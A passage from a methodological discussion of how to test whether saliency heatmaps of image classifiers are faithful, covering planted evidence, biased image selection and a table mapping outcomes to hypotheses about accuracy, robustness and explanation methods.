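| Convolutional, balanced | 86.2% | 94.4% | 95.5% | 94.9% |
| Convolutional, imbalanced | 92.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% | 53.1% |
| Transformer, balanced | 81.8% | 70.8% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Transformer, imbalanced | 95.8% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 49.1% |

The heatmaps of the more accurate networks had a smaller share of their importance on the object, but they may be just as faithful. For localisation, the accuracy hypothesis predicts a larger share. The difference in accuracy between the two convolutional rows is uncertain, because accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 11 to 12 points.

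The balanced transformer is harder to interpret. It may have used the background despite the balanced data, or the methods may work less well on transformers. Swapping the backgrounds at test time and counting how many predictions change would help decide between these possibilities.

The main limit of planted evidence is that results on artificial tasks may not carry over to natural images, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Even switching from a hand-built network to a trained one can change the result. In the cancellation test, this switch reduced the error of Integrated Gradients from 0.175 to 0.060, probably because trained networks spread the operation over many units. A coloured square is also small, sharply outlined and sufficient by itself, whereas the evidence for a bird may be spread over its beak, wings and posture. The experimenter should therefore repeat the comparison on natural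 photographs with human annotations, such as the eight data sets in *Saliency-Bench* (2023). This can show whether a pattern persists, but not whether the heatmaps are faithful.

### Which images to score

Scoring all test images tends to favour the more accurate network. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) looked for small sets of pixels that guarantee a prediction, and found smaller sets for correct predictions than for incorrect ones in both a standard and an adversarially trained network. Suppose heatmaps score 60 for correct predictions and 40 for incorrect ones, whatever the network. A network with 76% accuracy then averages 55.2 and one with 56% accuracy averages 51.2, although neither has better heatmaps for correct predictions or for incorrect ones.

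The usual remedy is to score only images that every network classifies correctly. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* does this, as does *Improving Network Interpretability via Explanation Consistency Evaluation* (2024) in its test of resistance to attacks. But this leaves only images that even the weakest network classifies correctly. On ImageNette, the smoothed robust model had an accuracy of 66.6%, so the selection must have excluded at least a third of the test images, including every image that only the standard model got right. This favours the robust model and hides part of any benefit from accuracy. With RISE, for example, robust networks had an advantage on correctly classified photographs but not on random ones. Matching the networks on accuracy does not solve the problem either, since two networks with 56% accuracy may both be right on as few as 12% of the images.

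A less visible kind of selection occurs when a method gives no useful answer for some images and the averages leave them out. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* reports that, on unaltered and correctly classified images, explanations were 28% smaller for the adversarially trained network than for the standard one. These averages leave out images whose prediction stays the same no matter how all the pixels change within the budget. This excluded 4% of images for the standard network and 52.3% for the adversarially trained one, so the two averages cover quite different sets of images. The exclusion probably understates the adversarially trained network's advantage, because the excluded images need no pixels to guarantee the prediction.

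It seems best to draw a random sample of images before looking at any predictions, always explain the predicted label, and report results both for the whole sample and for the images that every model classifies correctly. If the two sets of results differ, the conclusion applies only to one kind of image.

### What each outcome would mean

Agreement between explanation methods should not count as support for any of the hypotheses, because several methods can give the same explanation and all be wrong (Schuster and Boge, 2025, *How can we trust opaque systems?*). The experimenter can detect such shared errors by using planted evidence.

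In the table, "better" means better by more than the preset margin on planted evidence that every network has been shown to use. "No better" means the confidence interval rules out a difference that large.

| Outcome | Consequence for the hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Fully trained standard networks are better than both kinds of weaker standard network | Supports the accuracy hypothesis |
| Fully trained standard networks are no better than the weaker ones | Refutes the accuracy hypothesis for this range of accuracies |
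| Fully trained standard networks are better than checkpoints but not than networks trained on fewer images | Suggests an effect of training time, and does not support the accuracy hypothesis |
| Robust networks are better than standard networks of equal accuracy | Supports the robustness hypothesis |
| Robust networks are better than standard networks of equal accuracy, but worse than fully trained ones | Supports both hypotheses, with a loss from lower accuracy that outweighs the gain from robustness |
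| Robust networks are no better than standard networks of equal accuracy | Refutes the robustness hypothesis for these methods |
| Robust networks are better with gradient-based methods only | Supports the robustness hypothesis for those methods and refutes its general form |
| One explanation method leads on every kind of network | Supports the method hypothesis |
| The leading method changes from one kind of network to another | Refutes the method hypothesis in its general form |
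| Robust networks agree better with human masks on natural images, but are no better on planted evidence | Suggests that robust networks use different evidence, and does not support the claim that their explanations are more faithful |
| The confidence intervals include both zero and differences larger than the margin | Leaves the hypotheses open, and calls for more networks |
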